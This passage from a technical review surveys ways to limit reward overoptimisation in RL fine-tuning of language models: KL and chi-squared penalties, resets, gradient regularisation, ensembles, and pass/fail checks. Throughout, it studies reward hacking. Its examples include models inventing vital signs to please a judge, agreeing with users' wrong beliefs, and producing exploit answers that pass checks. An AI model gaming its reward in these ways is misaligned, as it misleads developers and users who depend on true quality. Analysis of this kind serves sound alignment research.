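The penalties also differed. Gao and colleagues subtracted theirs from the reward, while Ackermann and colleagues added theirs directly to the training loss, using the standard estimate from TRL, a popular software library. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) show that differentiating an estimate of the KL divergence does not usually give the gradient of the divergence itself, and they list TRL among the projects that may be affected. One common estimate still pulls the policy towards the reference, but in the simplest case it does so by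 lowering the divergence with the two distributions swapped. The penalty that helped on AlpacaFarm may therefore not have been the standard KL penalty.

So a penalty can beat a run stopped at a good point, but not reliably. It seems most likely to help when nothing else in the algorithm restrains the updates. For the standard penalty, the tie that Gao and colleagues found is still the better-controlled result, because they compared gold scores at equal divergence throughout training instead of at one chosen point per run.

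### Setting the limit in advance

Even when the resulting policies are equally good, stopping at the peak has a practical drawback, because the developer has to keep measuring quality during the run. Ackermann and colleagues could use a cheap judge model for this. The InstructGPT researchers chose their final checkpoints by human ratings, which cost much more. If an expert needs an hour to assess one answer, or if a flaw only appears after months of use, frequent checks aren't feasible.

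A developer can use experience from earlier runs to choose a penalty before training starts, and the penalty then slows training automatically. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the divergence levelled off when the penalty was strong enough, so the exact length of the run mattered less. The gold curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a rough setting is good enough if the proxy has not changed much since the peak was last measured.

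However, a good value of β doesn't carry over between proxies with different scales. Multiplying all proxy rewards by ten has the same effect on the tilted target as dividing β by ten. This may be one reason the best value was 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT but 0.2 in the *SuperHF* sweep. A limit on divergence in nats avoids this problem, and a developer can apply one without a penalty by ending the run when it reaches the limit. So any preset limit on divergence, with or without a penalty, has the advantage that the developer doesn't have to measure true reward during training.

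If the new reward model is much worse than the last one, a preset penalty tuned for the old model will let the policy go too far, but quality checks will reveal the decline. Using both makes sense when checks are practical. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, loosely constrained runs often peaked early and then declined, so a run with too weak a penalty still has to be stopped in time. The AlpacaFarm results for the KL penalty also come from runs that combined the penalty with quality checks.

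### Better methods than a fixed penalty

One alternative, called a reference reset, keeps the penalty but replaces the reference policy with the current policy after a set number of training steps, usually 200 in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. The policy stays close to its starting point within each stage of training, but it can move far from the original reference over several stages.

For the tilted target, resets should make no difference beyond weakening the penalty. Each completed stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, so after k stages

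$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the target for a single run with a penalty of β/k. Yet the two procedures produced different policies. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the preference labels and the final judgements. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets gave a win rate of 78.1% against the reference summaries, while the best fixed penalty gave 62.2%. Resets also did better for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model (76.4% against 68.5%) and the smaller of two Qwen models (70.2% against 54.1%). For the larger Qwen model, the fixed penalty did slightly better (82.5% against 82.0%).

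To test the formula directly, the researchers compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed β of 0.06. The proxy rewards became similar after several resets, as predicted, but the gold score was considerably higher with resets. Gradually lowering β while keeping the original reference also helped, though less. The course of training therefore affects the true reward even when theory predicts the same final policy. This summarisation comparison shows that a fixed reference can be a poor choice, but it had no unpenalised run, so it doesn't show whether a penalty beats stopping early. On AlpacaFarm, resets did worse than the ordinary penalty for the two larger models.

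Ackermann and colleagues explain the benefit of resets by the shape of the proxy reward. Imagine the average proxy reward as the height of a landscape, with each position representing one setting of the model's weights. The gradient gives the direction and steepness of the climb at each point. On a sharp peak, a tiny change in the weights loses a lot of reward, while on a broad hilltop it loses little. Gradient regularisation steers training towards broad hilltops by subtracting a penalty for steepness from the objective:

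$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

Here J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the weights, and γ sets the strength. In practice, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights a small step along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients indicates how the steepness is changing, and the algorithm uses it to adjust the update. This procedure does not refer to the starting model.

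A policy on a broad peak of the proxy reward should be safer than one on a sharp peak if true quality changes gradually between similar answers. In that case, a proxy that gives two nearly identical answers very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them, and a policy on a sharp peak is more likely to produce such pairs. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this argument for continuous outputs with normally distributed noise, so the proof does not directly apply to text. But in one of their summarisation runs with resets, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current outputs as the gradient shrank.

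Gradient regularisation does not protect against a proxy that is wrong over a broad region. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers in general may produce a gradual rise in reward instead of a sharp peak. The researchers acknowledge that the method could even worsen results if the proxy had flat but incorrect maxima, although they did not observe this.

Still, gradient regularisation gave the highest win rate at every model size on AlpacaFarm. For the 3B model, it beat the KL penalty by 6.4 points, and the researchers list only one value of γ for that model, so a wider search can't explain the lead. For the 1.5B model, it beat the KL penalty in all three repetitions, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, and reached its stopping point in less time. Resets beat gradient regularisation in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, where there was less overoptimisation to prevent. None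 of the AlpacaFarm runs combined gradient regularisation with a KL penalty, so a small penalty might still have helped.

Some drops in performance need a more specific remedy than a penalty. InstructGPT training reduced performance on standard reading tests, and raising the penalty coefficient β to 2, a hundred times its default, did not reverse the drop. Mixing pre-training text into training restored performance.

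An older alternative corrects the proxy by training several reward models and lowering an answer's score when they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, with different random initialisations of the scoring layer and different data orders. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five rewards, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The gold score came from a larger reward model with 7 billion parameters.

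In PPO without a KL penalty, both scoring rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold score. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation required β = 0.2, which significantly reduced the final gold score. A single reward model achieved its best final gold score at β = 0.01, where some overoptimisation remained. A developer who tunes β until overoptimisation disappears may therefore choose too strong a penalty.

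Ensembles take more compute to train and run, but later work has reduced the amount needed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single reward model with three scoring layers on a shared network led to gold scores similar to those from three separate models.

Gradient regularisation, with no limit on divergence, protected against a faulty learned reward better than a fixed KL penalty alone, at least on models of up to 3 billion parameters. But Coste and colleagues' results suggest that a small penalty can still be worth keeping alongside a better proxy. Their five reward models shared the same pre-training and data, so they probably shared some mistakes, and a scoring rule based on disagreement can't detect a mistake that all five make.

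## Does it matter which divergence or target is used?

Making a very rare output much more likely can add little KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit once in a billion attempts, and training raises that to once in a hundred. The exploit is now ten million times more common, but the KL divergence is only 0.01 × ln(10,000,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99), or about 0.15 nats. Shifting two equally likely outputs to 90% and 10% produces more than twice as much divergence. At β = 1, the gain in expected proxy reward exceeds the KL penalty if the exploit scores more than about 15 points above the average output. A KL penalty therefore protects against rare exploits only if their proxy rewards are not too extreme.

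### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when this weakness makes the penalty fail completely. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how quickly extreme values become rare under the reference policy. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if $P(X>x)$ falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{tx}\,P(X>x)$ grows without limit as x increases, for every t above zero.

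For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1, so its average is 1.5. A policy can move a little probability onto outputs that score above some threshold and otherwise copy the reference policy.

| Threshold | Reference probability of exceeding it | Policy's probability | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
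| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

The gain stays at 15 while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly change at such a small divergence, so the policy has an enormous proxy reward and almost no true gain. The result does not assume that the error is independent of the true reward.

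For the tilted target, the normalising constant Z is then infinite at every β, so there is no optimum. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, and so a highest score, which keeps Z finite. But the same trade-off appears over the range of scores the model can reach.

Rare high-scoring outputs raise the average proxy reward much less when its distribution has light tails. If the proxy reward follows a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion output scores about 6 standard deviations above average, so producing it 1% of the time gains only 0.06 standard deviations. Tilting the whole distribution gains 0.55 at the same divergence of 0.15 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the tilted target's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The earlier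 example with normally distributed noise is one such case.

The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. A run can only reinforce outputs that it samples, and it might never sample a one-in-a-billion exploit. The researchers think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both keep growing, which could still raise the true reward. They are more pessimistic about a hard cap on KL divergence. Once the policy reaches the cap, they argue, it can gain more proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme and letting its other answers get worse. Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. For example, a trading system would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both fell below the range.

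The researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. So did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore offer little opportunity for the heavy-tailed failure, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

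If tails are light, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the proxy's errors depend on true quality. In their example, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy adds normal noise with a variance of 4, but only to outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet as the proxy score required for selection rises, nearly all the selected outputs are mediocre ones with large positive noise. They give the limiting true reward as 0. It is actually 1, but in either case true reward stops growing, so light tails alone do not make a KL penalty sufficient.

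### A divergence that charges more for rare outputs

The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of policy to reference probability directly, without taking its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1$$

Raising the probability of the one-in-a-billion exploit to 1% gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.01² / 10⁻⁹, or about 100,000. In the heavy-tailed table, the three policies have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000, 10 million and 1 billion, the reverse of their order by KL divergence.

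A limit on chi-squared divergence also limits how much larger the proxy's errors can be on the trained policy's outputs than on the reference policy's. If the proxy's root-mean-square error is 0.1 under the reference policy, its average absolute error under the trained policy is at most 0.1 × √(1 + χ²). This bound is 0.2 at a chi-squared divergence of 3, and 1 at a divergence of 99. A limit on KL divergence gives no comparable bound. The proxy's root-mean-square error can be below 0.1 even if its error is 3,000 on an output that the reference policy produces one time in a billion. Under a policy that produces this output 1% of the time, the proxy's average error is 30, although that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats.

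This argument is about coverage, meaning how well the outputs used to learn or check the reward represent those the trained policy will produce. Coverage matters most when the data are fixed before training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes earlier work in that setting by Huang and colleagues, who proposed chi-squared divergence as a theoretically better-grounded replacement for KL in a method similar to direct preference optimisation. That work was mainly theoretical, so the experiments in *Correlated Proxies* are more informative about true reward.

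### A guaranteed gain in true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a modest assumption: under the reference policy, the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation. In this section, the letter r on its own means that correlation, not the proxy reward r(y). Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let g be the trained policy's average proxy reward on that scale. A simple form of the guarantee is

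$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\; r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

The first of the proof's three steps is to write the standardised true reward as r times the standardised proxy reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder e. Under the reference policy, e has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with the proxy.

Next, let w(y) be the ratio of policy to reference probability. An average over the policy's outputs equals an average over the reference policy's outputs with weights w, so

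$$\text{true gain}=r\,g+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[(w-1)\,e\bigr]$$

Subtracting 1 from w doesn't change the average of w·e under the reference policy, because e averages zero there. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at least minus the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of e is 1 and that of w − 1 is √χ², which gives the bound.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tightens this bound by replacing χ² under the square root with χ² − g². The subtraction is valid because the part of w − 1 that is proportional to the proxy reward, which produces the gain g, is uncorrelated with e. The tighter bound guarantees a true gain whenever g/√χ² exceeds √(1 − r²). Laidlaw and colleagues write their bound differently, but it has the same break-even point.

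| Correlation r | Weight of √χ² relative to proxy gain, √(1 − r²)/r | Lowest g/√χ² that guarantees a true gain, √(1 − r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The simple bound can't guarantee anything for correlations below about 0.71, because the middle column then exceeds 1 and the ratio g/√χ² never can. The sharper bound can still give a guarantee there. In both bounds, the weight on the divergence shrinks as the proxy improves and reaches zero only when the correlation is perfect. At r = 0.9, a correlation many people would consider good for a reward model, the weight is still almost 0.5.

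The three-outcome model shows how much the choice of divergence can matter. If the objective subtracts c × χ² from the proxy reward, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{r(y)-\tau}{2c}\right)$$

where τ makes the probabilities add up to one. An output's weight now rises in a straight line with its proxy reward, instead of exponentially. At the best KL penalty, the tilt multiplies an exploit's probability 30 times as much as a good output's. With c = 0.051, the chi-squared target multiplies it only twice as much. As a result, 98% of outputs are good and 2% are exploits, compared with 62.5% and 19% for the best KL penalty.

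That advantage depends on good outputs being fairly common to begin with. A chi-squared penalty makes a one-in-a-billion output almost impossible to reach, whether it is an exploit or an excellent answer.

Applying the guarantee also requires estimating r, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, and a small sample can give a dangerously high estimate. In the three-outcome model, r is 0.978, but only one output in a thousand is an exploit, so a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. The two rewards then agree on every sampled output, the estimate of r is exactly 1, and the formula gives a penalty of zero.

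### Constraining actions or visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true reward is based on commuting time. Without a constraint, automated cars block the motorway on-ramps, which speeds up traffic already on the motorway. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause, and in a diabetes simulator it measures the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health. In a small gridworld, the proxy rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The last environment is ordinary language-model training, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

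The researchers compared KL with chi-squared divergence, and penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy. A penalty on actions compares what the two policies would do in each situation that the trained policy reaches. A penalty on occupancy compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

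| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
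| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty left the policy worse than the reference in all five environments, and every penalty did far better. Outside the gridworld, switching from KL to chi-squared made less difference than switching the penalty from actions to occupancy. For glucose, neither action penalty improved on the reference policy, while both occupancy penalties recovered most of the gain from training on the true reward, which reached −43.4. When the researchers compared only the states visited, KL scored higher than chi-squared in the traffic and pandemic simulators, although its traffic results varied enormously between runs.

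The glucose result occurs because giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little, but over many steps moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the average divergence per step allows this. A policy that diverges by 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 steps diverges by 10 nats over the whole episode, about the same divergence as choosing the best of 60,000 outputs.

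For a language model that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so the table has no separate occupancy results. The distinction should matter more for models that hold long conversations or use tools, where early actions determine which situations come later. In the single-reply case, chi-squared did slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81), but the difference is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The researchers chose each penalty's strength by the true reward it produced, so the table shows each method at the best strength they tried.

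Occupancy is also harder to control than actions, because it has to be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that this network was undertrained, so some policies still visited situations that the reference policy never reached, where the guarantee does not apply. Training the network for longer reduced those visits.

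Liu and colleagues then trained policies to maximise the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation, r. These policies beat the earlier method in that worst case, but the paper reports only that they remained competitive on the actual true reward. Liu and colleagues did not measure the correlation directly. They tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result. For the language model this was 0.4, at which a policy needs g/√χ² above 0.92 to guarantee a gain in true reward. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the method improves worst-case reward than that it raises actual true reward.

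### Finding the errors before training

Attempts to correct the proxy have the same problem as estimates of r from typical outputs, because experts who label the reference policy's outputs will rarely see the exploits that training later makes common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) keeps the KL penalty and its tilted target but changes which outputs the experts label.

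Their bound concerns the shortfall in KL-penalised true reward, compared with training on the true reward itself. The shortfall is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\times\text{coverage factor}\times\text{variance of the remaining error}$$

The variance is taken over the distribution that the labelled outputs come from. The coverage factor is the largest value, across all outputs and all policies that training might produce, of an output's probability under the policy divided by its probability of being selected for labelling. It is huge if training could produce a policy that often gives an output the experts would almost never see.

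Envelope sampling minimises the worst-case coverage factor. Each reward within a chosen distance of the current judge model's scores has a corresponding tilted target. The envelope assigns each output the highest probability that any of these targets gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In practice, the developer first trains a policy against the uncorrected judge, then samples from it while favouring its less probable outputs. Favouring these outputs matters when the judge overrates several kinds of output by different amounts, since the policy may produce mostly the kind with the highest score. The researchers assume that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge's scores, but acknowledge that this is usually impossible to verify.

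In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge scored notes for completeness and overrated those with invented vital signs. A stronger model rewrote the judge's marking criteria after seeing eight labelled notes, drawn either from the starting model or from the envelope. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labelled those notes and also graded the finished ones.

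| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling the starting model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Choosing better notes to label prevented a large drop in the true score, which still ended only 0.007 above the starting model's. No physicians graded the notes, so the result depends on the grader not missing the same problems as the judge.

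The other experiment used trivia questions on which the user believed a wrong answer. The starting model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. A judge that preferred agreement with the user would have raised this to 37.7% under the tilted target. After 256 labels, the error rate was still above 33% when the labelled answers were sampled from the starting model, but 2.1% when they were sampled from the envelope, so the true reward did rise in this case. However, the researchers allowed only two answers per question, calculated the tilted target exactly, and corrected the judge only on the answers they had labelled. The experiment isolates the value of finding the judge's errors, but does not test whether a corrected judge would generalise to new questions.

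### Matching the target directly

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the tilted target, but trains the policy by minimising the squared difference between its log-probability and the target's. A small additional network estimates the target's normalising constant. The method multiplies the reward by 15, which corresponds to a penalty strength of 1/15.

Dividing the log-probabilities by the answer's length makes the constraint much weaker than one would expect from that figure. The method does this to keep long answers from destabilising training, but it leaves the reward term unchanged. If the loss reached zero, the exponent in the tilt would then be multiplied by the number of tokens, so a 1,000-token answer would have an effective penalty strength a thousand times smaller. The policy therefore matches a length-dependent version of the tilted target.

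Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% accuracy with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO, up from 22.7% before training. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6%, 32.0% and 32.5%, respectively. At each model size, PPO and GRPO both beat FlowRL on one of the six benchmarks. FlowRL also scored highest on three programming benchmarks.

These gains are hard to attribute to the target, because the KL-penalised objective has the same optimum. Any difference has to come from the route training takes or from changes such as the length adjustment. When Zhu and colleagues removed the correction for samples from a slightly older version of the policy, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below both rival methods. The rewards also came from checking final outcomes, so the experiments compare ways of reaching high accuracy but don't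 test whether matching the target protects true performance when the reward is a learned proxy.

### Penalising only doubtful outputs

Both divergences apply to every output, including those that the proxy scores correctly. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a KL penalty only where the proxy reward looks unreliable. The paper studies image generators, for which the proxy might be a program that checks whether a picture contains the requested objects. Two other reward models score the same images, and the method applies the penalty to images that the proxy ranks much higher in their batch than the other two models do. About 10% of images receive the penalty.

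The method resets the reference during training, which changes the penalty's target, and adds a bonus for unusual images among those with above-average rewards. The results below come from the object-checking task after 2,000 steps. The columns after the first are quality scores that the training did not directly optimise.

| | Proxy | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | ClipScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
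| Starting model | 0.63 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 4.91 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 28.5 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 5.15 | 22.50 | 0.97 | 28.7 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 29.4 | 9.27 |

GARDO kept the full gain in proxy reward and avoided most of the damage to image quality. But the ordinary penalty scored better on four of the five quality measures, though lower on the proxy. Which policy has the higher true reward depends on how much a user values getting the requested objects right compared with the other qualities. Two of the quality measures, Aesthetic and ImageReward, are not independent evidence of GARDO's success, because GARDO also uses them to identify suspect images.

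The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selective penalty either, because a version without the diversity bonus still included reference resets. That version's HPSv3 score fell to 8.61, below the starting model's 9.70. Shared errors are also a problem, as they are for reward-model ensembles. If all the models overrate an exploit, a selective penalty won't apply to it, but an ordinary one still will.

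## What changes in theory when the reward is a pass/fail check?

In the three-outcome model, some β above zero was best because the proxy ranked exploits above good outputs. A pass/fail check can't produce that ranking because it gives every output it accepts a reward of 1 and every other output 0. An exploit that passes therefore gets the same reward as a correct answer.

### Every passing output gains by the same factor

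With a binary reward, the tilted target's factor exp(r(y)/β) is the same for all passing outputs on a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{exploit})}{\pi^{*}(\text{correct answer})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{exploit})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct answer})}$$

If one in ten of the reference policy's passing answers to a prompt is an exploit, then one in ten of the target policy's passing answers is too, at every β above zero. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe this as a filter that makes passing answers more common without changing the mix among them.

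The covariance rule then settles how the true reward v depends on β. Let p be the pass rate on a prompt, and λ = 1/β as before. For a binary reward,

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[v]=\mathrm{Cov}(v,r)=p\,(1-p)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[v\mid\text{pass}]-\mathbb{E}[v\mid\text{fail}]\bigr)$$

The tilt doesn't change the relative probabilities among passing outputs or among failing ones, so each group's average true reward stays at its reference value, and the difference between them never changes sign. If passing outputs are better on average than failing ones, loosening the penalty always raises the true reward. If they are worse, any training against the check lowers it. The best β for a single prompt is therefore never an intermediate value, even if the check rejects some correct answers.

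In the three-outcome model, a pass/fail check corresponds to Δ = 0, where exploits and good outputs both score 1. The earlier formula for the best λ contains ln(0.899/(0.001Δ)), which grows without limit as Δ approaches zero. The last column of the table repeats the earlier results for Δ = 1.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Good outputs | Exploits | Good outputs if exploits score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
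| no training | 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 23% | 0.2% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 45% | 0.4% | 44% |
| 0.29 | 1.25 | 76% | 0.8% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.95 | 93% | 0.9% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 2.29 | 99% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| approaching 0 | 2.29 | 99% | 1.0% | approaching 0% |

The share of good outputs rises towards 0.1/0.101, or about 99%. Exploits also become ten times more common, because every output that passes the check does, but they never displace the good outputs.

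This depends on an exact tie. Suppose training adds a 0.1 bonus for neat formatting that only the exploits earn in this model. The best β is then about 0.12, which gives 97.5% good outputs, while β = 0.01 gives 0.5%. A reward that combines a correctness check with smaller terms for format or length can therefore behave like a learned proxy when the penalty is weak.

Another exception arises when exploits do harm and the same β applies to many prompts. Suppose half the prompts are solvable, and the reference policy passes on them half the time, always with a correct answer worth 1. The other prompts have no solution, and the reference policy passes on them once in a thousand attempts, always with an exploit worth −1. The average true reward is 0.25 before training and 0.47 at β = 0.29, but it falls to 0 as β approaches zero. Pass rates on the solvable prompts are already close to 100% at β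 = 0.29, so loosening the penalty further mostly adds exploits on the unsolvable ones. If exploits were worth 0 instead, the average would keep rising toward 0.5.

The exploit share pooled across all prompts can rise even if the share on each prompt stays the same. Hard prompts gain the most passing answers, and exploits often make up a larger share of the passing answers on those prompts. Li and colleagues calculate that this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points in their experiment. A rising pooled share is therefore weak evidence that training favours exploits.

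### The limit, and what happens at exactly zero

As β approaches zero, the tilted target approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing, which removes every failing output and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves this convergence and shows that this policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any policy that always passes. The divergence is ln(1/p), where p is now the reference policy's pass rate. It is 2.29 nats for the 10.1% pass rate in the table and 6.9 nats for a prompt with a pass rate of one in a thousand.

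The same work gives the β needed for a chosen pass rate. A 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. A single β therefore holds training back most on hard prompts. At β = 0.2, the target passes 99% of the time on prompts the reference policy passes half the time, but only 13% of the time on prompts it passes once in a thousand attempts.

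At exactly β = 0, the objective depends only on the pass rate, so in the model a policy that gives only good outputs scores the same as one that gives only exploits. Any positive β breaks the tie, but the effect is weak. The exploit-only policy is 6.9 nats from the reference, against 2.3 for the limiting policy, so its penalised score is lower by 4.6β. At β = 0.001 the gap is less than 0.005, which noise in training could easily hide. The penalty also ranks the limiting policy, with its 1% of exploits, very slightly above a policy that gives only good outputs.

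Without a penalty, the path that training takes decides which passing outputs survive. In the idealised run that passes through every tilted target in turn, the mix stays fixed, so the run approaches the limiting policy without any penalty. Under ordinary gradient ascent with a separate score for each output, two passing outputs with probabilities π₁ and π₂ change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-p)$$

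where p is the policy's current pass rate. The more common output pulls further ahead. In the three-outcome model, where good outputs have a large head start, only about one passing output in 3,000 is an exploit by the time 99% of outputs pass, compared with one in 101 at the tilted target. On a prompt where the exploit starts out more common than the correct answer, the same rule drives the correct answer out. A penalty that preserves the reference mix would do harm in the first case and good in the second.

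A real network can't adjust each output separately, so training with a small β can leave it far from the target policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example that uses sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, and the target policy would spread its outputs over all nine passing sequences. The model being trained chooses the last token without access to the first, but it can still pass reliably by repeating one token. At β = 0.2, 97% of its outputs are the three sequences that repeat a token throughout, and at β = 0.1, 97% are a single sequence.

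Exact gradient ascent also collapsed for small β even when the model could represent the target perfectly, though starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. So training may never reach the policy that the limit describes, and which passing answers the trained model favors can depend on how easily the network can learn to produce them.

### Wrong answers that many prompts share

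An answer that passes on many prompts should be easy to learn, because training on each prompt changes the weights that produce answers to the others. Li and colleagues tested this with 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters. The only possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings, so the researchers could compute each answer's probability exactly.

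On each problem, the check accepted the correct product and one wrong string. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of errors in the check constant. Before reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy was 0.441, and the wrong string made up 0.128 of its passing answers, averaged over problems. If the filter result held exactly, that share would stay at 0.128 after training.

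When each problem had its own wrong string, training lowered the exploit share to 0.025 and raised accuracy to 0.974. When all problems shared one string, the exploit share ended at 0.160 on average, with an accuracy of 0.840. The second average hides a lot of variation: the ten runs ended anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56, and their median of 0.11 was below the starting value. These runs used the smallest learning rate that brought the pass rate close to its best. Other settings gave clearer results:

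| Training method | Change in exploit share, separate wrong strings | Change in exploit share, one shared string |
|---|---|---|
| Adam optimiser, learning rate chosen by pass rate | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −0.103 | +0.663 |

Sharing a wrong string raised the exploit share compared with using separate strings at every learning rate where training was stable. Whether the share ended above or below its starting value depended on the learning rate. A developer could easily miss the damage, because at a learning rate of 0.003 the pass rate with one shared string was still essentially 100%.

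To confirm the cause, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that training on one couldn't affect another. The dependence on sharing almost disappeared. With one wrong string common to all problems, the separate copies lowered the exploit share by 0.090 and reached an accuracy of 0.959.

The explanation starts from the fact that policy-gradient training compares each answer's reward with the average. Let p be the pass rate, and assume it is the same on every prompt. An answer that passes scores 1 − p above average, and one that fails scores p below it. For a given wrong answer, add up the policy's probability of producing it over the prompts where it passes, and call the total A. Let R be the total over the prompts where it fails. If training on each prompt affects the others equally, the net push on the answer is proportional to

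$$A\,(1-p)-R\,p$$

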